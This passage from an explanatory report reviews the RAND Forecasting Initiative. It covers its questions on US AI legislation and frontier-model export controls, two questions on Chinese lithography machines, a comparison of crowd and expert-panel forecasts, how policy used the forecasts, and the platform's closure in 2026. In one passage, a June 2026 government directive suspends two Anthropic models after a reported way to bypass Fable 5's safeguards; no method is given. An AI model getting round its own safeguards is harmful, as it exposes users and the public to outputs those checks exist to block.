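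No qualifying law passed, so none of this mattered. The crowd's final forecast was 1%, with a Brier score of 0.0002. Unlike on export controls, the crowd had been right for a long time. The 5 December page shows no change since 6 June, and the pages for forecasts made on 17 July and 24 September also show no change. Metaculus forecasters were at 1% on a similar question in October.

The question was probably easy, however. Congress had not yet established a broad framework for regulating AI, so a forecaster using only the base rate would have given a low probability.

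The 1% covered only federal legislation, so it did not imply that AI would go unregulated in the United States. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) lists a series of state laws, including a California law, in effect since January 2026, on the safety of the most advanced models. A company trying to work out its legal duties would have needed forecasts about legislation in California and New York as well as federal legislation.

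### Controls on frontier models

On 4 November 2025, with no replacement for the January rule in place, RFI asked more narrowly whether the government would introduce new or expanded controls "explicitly targeting frontier AI model development" by 31 July 2026. Controls could qualify if they covered exports of the weights of frontier models (the most advanced ones), computing resources designated for training them, or cloud access for developing them. A chip control that did not mention AI development would not count.

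The RAND Forecasting Initiative had also fixed some problems with the earlier wording. "New or expanded" now meant controls issued during the forecast period, so a replacement weaker than the January 2025 rule could count. The controls had to be legally enforceable, and the text of the regulation had to identify AI models, weights or training as the subject of the controls. As before, they had to apply broadly and not to a single country or entity.

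In June 2026, the government took two steps that tested these criteria. The first was an executive order on 2 June. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI, the order provided for the government to see certain models before anyone else outside the developer, and the threshold for which models it covered was classified. The arrangement was voluntary and restricted no exports, so it clearly did not meet the criteria.

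The second step is much harder to classify. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the AI company Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to ensure it complied. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips used to train it. The abandoned rule of January 2025 would have covered model weights.

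The directive met several of the conditions, since it was binding, named two frontier models and took effect within the period. The government had reversed the ban on Fable 5 by 1 July, but this would not have mattered, because the criteria specified when a control had to take effect, not how long it had to last.

The directive probably failed other conditions. It restricted the use of finished models, whereas the question was about the development of new ones, and it did not mention the transfer of weights. A letter to one company is also not obviously a "regulation", and the staff would have needed an official announcement or publication to verify it.

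The condition about a "single country or entity" could be read either way, because the directive covered foreigners from every country but bound only one American company. The directive was broad enough if "entity" meant the foreign buyer, as it does on the Commerce Department's Entity List, but not if it meant the exporter. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that the administration extended its restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which would weaken the objection that only one company was affected.

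On balance, No is the better reading, mainly because the question asked about development. An official who had relied on a low forecast would still have been badly surprised in June, when a single letter led to the withdrawal of a model that, according to Anthropic, hundreds of millions of people had access to. The staff had based the criteria on the previous administration's rule, a published regulation with compute thresholds and tiers of countries, but the next major control took a different form.

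It is unclear what probability the crowd last gave this question and whether the staff ever resolved it. The question was still open in March 2026 and was due to close on 1 August, but the platform had shut down by then. The RAND Forecasting Initiative counts 298 of its questions as scored, and more than a hundred others were never scored.

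## What the forecasts were used for, and the closure in 2026

The best-documented use of RFI's forecasts involved two questions about whether a Chinese organisation would build its own advanced lithography machines by a certain date. RFI staff wrote the questions in autumn 2024 with Ying Yi Dang, a technology fellow at RAND who was studying how China might respond to American export controls on chipmaking. The staff never intended to score them. RAND later compared the crowd's answers with those of an expert panel.

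### Two questions about Chinese lithography machines

Lithography machines use light to print patterns on silicon wafers, the discs that are cut into chips. The best of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, called immersion machines, focus the light further through a layer of water. They can make chips of the "7 nm" generation, which the Taiwanese company TSMC first produced in 2018, by printing in several passes. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finer patterns of later generations. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of EUV machines, and it had almost 99% of the market for immersion DUV machines in 2024.

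Because one supplier is so dominant, a few governments can keep the machines out of China. The United States pressed the Netherlands to block an EUV sale in 2019, and export controls have kept all EUV machines out of China since (Low, Turner and Dean, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, AI Futures Project, 2026). China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, but successive rules blocked many advanced models. Chinese-made machines would weaken these controls by letting China make more 7 nm chips with DUV and better chips with EUV.

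The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether a Chinese organisation would produce DUV immersion machines that could process at least 140 wafers an hour before 1 January 2026. It also asked whether a Chinese organisation would produce EUV machines that could process at least 90 wafers an hour before 1 January 2030. The Initiative treated these speeds as the minimum for high-volume manufacturing, so a laboratory prototype that could print a few working chips but was far too slow for a factory would not count.

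Dang's larger concern was whether China could make enough equipment to produce all its own advanced AI chips, and one fast machine would leave it far short.

Forecasting closed on 30 November 2024, more than five years before the EUV deadline. The staff told forecasters that the questions would not be scored because the stakeholder was interested in a longer time horizon. The early close gave the researchers a snapshot to compare with other forecasts. It probably also suited their timetable, since Dang's fellowship ended in December 2024. But without scoring, forecasters lost the usual reward for accuracy, and they could not revise their forecasts when the Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was testing a domestic immersion machine.

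In early November 2024, with 25 days left, the crowd put the chance at 25% for DUV and 32% for EUV, according to one forecaster's page on the RAND Forecasting Initiative site. EUV had the higher probability, despite being the harder machine, because it had four more years. That forecaster was close to the crowd on DUV, at 20%, but gave EUV only 5%.

Dang's project had started from the effects of export controls, which a single probability cannot show. Without the controls, the 25% probability might have been 15% if they were driving Chinese chipmakers to support domestic suppliers, or 40% if they were cutting those suppliers off from foreign parts. The staff could have asked for two forecasts, one assuming the controls stayed and one assuming Washington lifted them. Events would have tested only one, but that would have mattered little because nobody was going to score the questions.

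### The crowd and the expert panel

Dang's team had planned to compare the crowd with RAND's analysts. RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap*, published in May 2026, instead compared the crowd with the Delphi method, a procedure developed at RAND in which selected experts give estimates over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. Forecasters on the platform could also see the group's answer, but anyone could join, and they could revise their forecasts on any day. The two methods therefore differ in who forecasts as well as in how forecasters exchange views, and even a large difference in accuracy would not show which of these mattered.

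ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026), a short piece on a site that summarizes think-tank reports, says that the panel was slightly more accurate and that both groups named similar influences on China's progress. It also says that RAND recommended further data collection and training for forecasters. This account is second-hand, and RAND's own abstract gives no result.

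Even if the summary is right, a slight lead would mean very little, because only the DUV question could have had an answer by May 2026. The EUV deadline is still years away.

That answer was almost certainly No. Chinese companies had immersion prototypes in 2025, but the first reports of regular production came in late July 2026, seven months after the deadline. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) named the lead producer as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Tom's Hardware reported a plan for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and said ASML's market value fell by roughly $44 billion on the news, so investors had evidently not expected it so soon. The machines still needed testing, according to the Chinese financial news report *中国企业启动国产浸没式DUV光刻机量产* (CFi.CN, 2026). However, the question's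 title required a machine "capable of" 140 wafers an hour, and a sufficiently fast prototype from 2025 might have met that condition.

If the answer was No, the crowd's 25% has a Brier score of 0.125. If the panel had said 15%, to take a hypothetical figure, its score would be 0.045, which is better because lower scores are better. But even if 25% had been exactly the right probability, the answer would have been No three times out of four, and each time the panel would have scored better despite its worse forecast. If 15% was right instead, it would take about a hundred independent questions like this one before the results could be expected to favour the panel's figure by twenty to one.

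### How much depended on the wording

Low, Turner and Dean called the forecasts on RFI and Metaculus useful, but objected that they were sensitive to wording and lacked detailed reasoning and data. Their example of bad wording was a Metaculus question that depended on the phrase "fully functional EUV lithography machine". A single prototype might satisfy that many years before any factory could use the design. A prototype is much less likely to meet RFI's requirement of 90 wafers an hour.

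A precisely worded question can still be about the wrong event. Low, Turner and Dean wanted to know when Chinese lithography machines would enter large-scale commercial use, with DUV machines making 7 nm chips and EUV machines making 5 nm chips. They estimated the dates from how long the same steps had taken elsewhere. In one method, they counted from the start of an industry's effort. The world's chip industry took 23 years to get from its first EUV consortium in 1997 to commercial 5 nm production in 2020, so a Chinese effort that began in 2015 would get there in 2038. In the other method, they matched China's latest prototype to an old ASML machine and added the years that ASML's technology then took to reach large-scale commercial use.

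| Chinese milestone | Starting point | Years added | Estimated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm chips with DUV | First DUV effort in 2002, or first simple DUV machine in 2011 | 30 or 27 | 2032 or 2038 |
| 7 nm chips with DUV | Prototype of 2025 | 8 or 11 | 2033 or 2036 |
| 5 nm chips with EUV | Start of EUV effort in 2015 or 2021 | 23 | 2038 or 2044 |
| 5 nm chips with EUV | Prototype of 2025 | 12 or 14 | 2037 or 2039 |

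The prototype method gives a date closer to the crowd's forecasts when it is applied to a milestone closer to RFI's questions. Low, Turner and Dean judged China's 2025 DUV prototype to be about level with ASML's machines of 2007. Two years later, ASML shipped the first model in what became its main line of immersion machines. The same interval would bring China to that stage in 2027, six to nine years before large-scale 7 nm production. The estimate for DUV therefore depends heavily on the choice of milestone, and a 25% chance of success by the end of 2025 was optimistic but not absurd.

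It makes much less difference for EUV. ASML shipped its first high-volume EUV machine in 2017, nine to eleven years after the demonstration tools that China's prototype resembles. At the same pace, China would ship its own in 2034 to 2036, still well past RFI's deadline. The crowd's 32% forecast was justified only if there was some reason to think that China would move much faster than ASML had.

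China knows which approaches worked, has hired former ASML staff, and has far more state money behind the effort than ASML's suppliers had. Low, Turner and Dean list all of these advantages, and concede that ASML is their only example of success with EUV. But Chinese suppliers have less experience, and chipmakers have been reluctant to test inferior domestic machines in their factories. The prototype had still made no chips by August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). The forecaster who said 5% looks more accurate than the crowd.

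As for the missing reasoning, RFI did collect it. The platform's forecasters wrote 183,752 rationales over its lifetime, about nine for every ten forecasts. Most were probably too short to match the step-by-step estimates above, but for Dang's purposes they could have been worth more than the probabilities. Dang had listed five ways in which China might get the machines:

- developing its own equipment;
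- forming partnerships with foreign companies outside the controls;
- recruiting foreign engineers;
- taking foreign machines apart to copy them;
- stealing technology or acquiring it through front companies.

Each would require a different American response, and a figure of 32% does not distinguish between them. China's EUV prototype reportedly relied on former ASML employees and on parts salvaged from old ASML machines. A rationale that predicted this in 2024 would have directed officials' attention to recruitment and the second-hand market. The public can no longer search the forecasters' comments for such a rationale, because the RAND Forecasting Initiative removed them when it closed the site.

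### Forecasts delivered and decisions changed

RAND's review of 2024 mostly described planned uses of the forecasts. The exception was the set of forecasts on security hotspots. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, an unnamed government office was already using these in a wider effort to understand unlikely but damaging events and make decision-makers more aware of them. The forecasts' subjects included economic crises in Africa and South America, hostile action in the South China Sea, and China's AI technology.

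That shows that forecasts reached a government office with a use for them, but not that anyone acted differently as a result. An official might read that a clash at sea has a 4% chance, accept the figure, and reasonably change nothing. RAND's review named no decision that a forecast had altered. This is weak evidence that there were none, because the office was anonymous and such work is often confidential.

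Earlier programmes give more cause for doubt. *A Case Study of Crowdsourcing in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) describes how American intelligence agencies sponsored crowd forecasting from 2010 to 2020 but struggled to work it systematically into their analysis. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking*, which proposes testing forecasts in foreign policy, cites a study, possibly the same one, that found policymakers had essentially ignored the results of two such efforts.

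The Federation of American Scientists blamed this largely on internal politics, saying that leaders had not given busy analysts enough reason to take part. In the memo, it advised presenting any new programme as a complement to traditional analysis, which suggests that some analysts had seen the old ones as a threat. The Federation named RFI as a possible host for a new programme, which is a sign of RFI's reputation. But it asked the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to "resume" its work on crowd forecasting, which implies that the office had stopped.

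RFI avoided part of the political problem by working outside the agencies, so intelligence analysts did not have to compete with the crowd in front of their superiors. But this also meant that agencies did not have to respond to the crowd's forecasts. The Federation wanted forecasts included in regular intelligence briefings, and a review process to assess how they had influenced decisions and what came of those decisions. Such a review would have supplied the evidence missing for RFI.

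The memo opens with a quotation from RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, who reasoned that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had cost trillions of dollars, so forecasting strategies even one percentage point more accurately would be worth tens of billions. This is true only if the better forecast changes a decision. For example, the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would close China's remaining legal route to ASML's immersion machines. The cost to ASML could be considerable, as China accounted for roughly 16% of its net sales in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times. A legislator might support the bill if China seemed unlikely to build adequate machines of its own soon, and oppose it otherwise. If that legislator would switch sides at a probability of 50%, improving the forecast from 25% to 10% would not change the vote, however much it improved the Brier score, but moving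 it from 45% to 55% could.

RFI addressed this problem in its later work on methods. In *Integrated strategic forecasting*, a paper RAND wrote with Metaculus, Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman propose choosing questions by the value of their information, which depends on how uncertain the answer is and how much it matters to the policy. Their procedure combines scenarios like CSET's with RFI's drivers and signals. Analysts would then use the forecasts' probabilities and rationales to revise the scenarios, reconsider their assumptions when an outcome surprises them, and brief policymakers in time for the planning cycle. The paper answers some of the objections to RFI's earlier questions, but it does not report any decision that the method improved.

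The same is true of *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, a May 2026 RAND paper by Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro. They advise intelligence analysts to use forecasting alongside established techniques such as scenario planning and red teaming, in which analysts take the adversary's side. RFI's clearest influence was thus on research, much of it about how to forecast.

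### The closure

RFI closed between mid-March 2026, when at least one question was still open, and 1 August, when the archive was online. In late July, RAND's page on its Global and Emerging Risks division still listed Marie Jones and Anthony Vassalo as the initiative's directors, but the page may have been out of date. The notice on the archive includes no date or reason for the closure, and RAND has not publicly explained it.

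By 2026, the best AI systems forecast nearly as well as skilled humans in Metaculus's tests. There is no evidence that this influenced RAND's decision.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative describes the archive as permanent. It includes the overall totals, the accuracy rankings for all seven seasons under forecasters' chosen usernames, and the 298 scored questions, each with its outcome and a chart of the daily crowd forecast. Readers can check how accurate the crowd was at different times, as with the export figures, but they cannot test whether a different way of combining the forecasts would have worked better, because the archive does not show individual forecasts.

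The question archive leaves out the other 111 published questions. Visitors can still find a 2022 question about SMEE, long China's leading lithography company. The crowd's final forecast was 3%, and the answer was No. The RAND Forecasting Initiative resolved the question using the product list on SMEE's website, although SMEE had not commercially sold the most advanced machine already listed there. The two questions written with Dang had better criteria but were never scored. Anyone checking the crowd's EUV forecast in 2030 will have to rely on RAND's study or saved copies of the old site.
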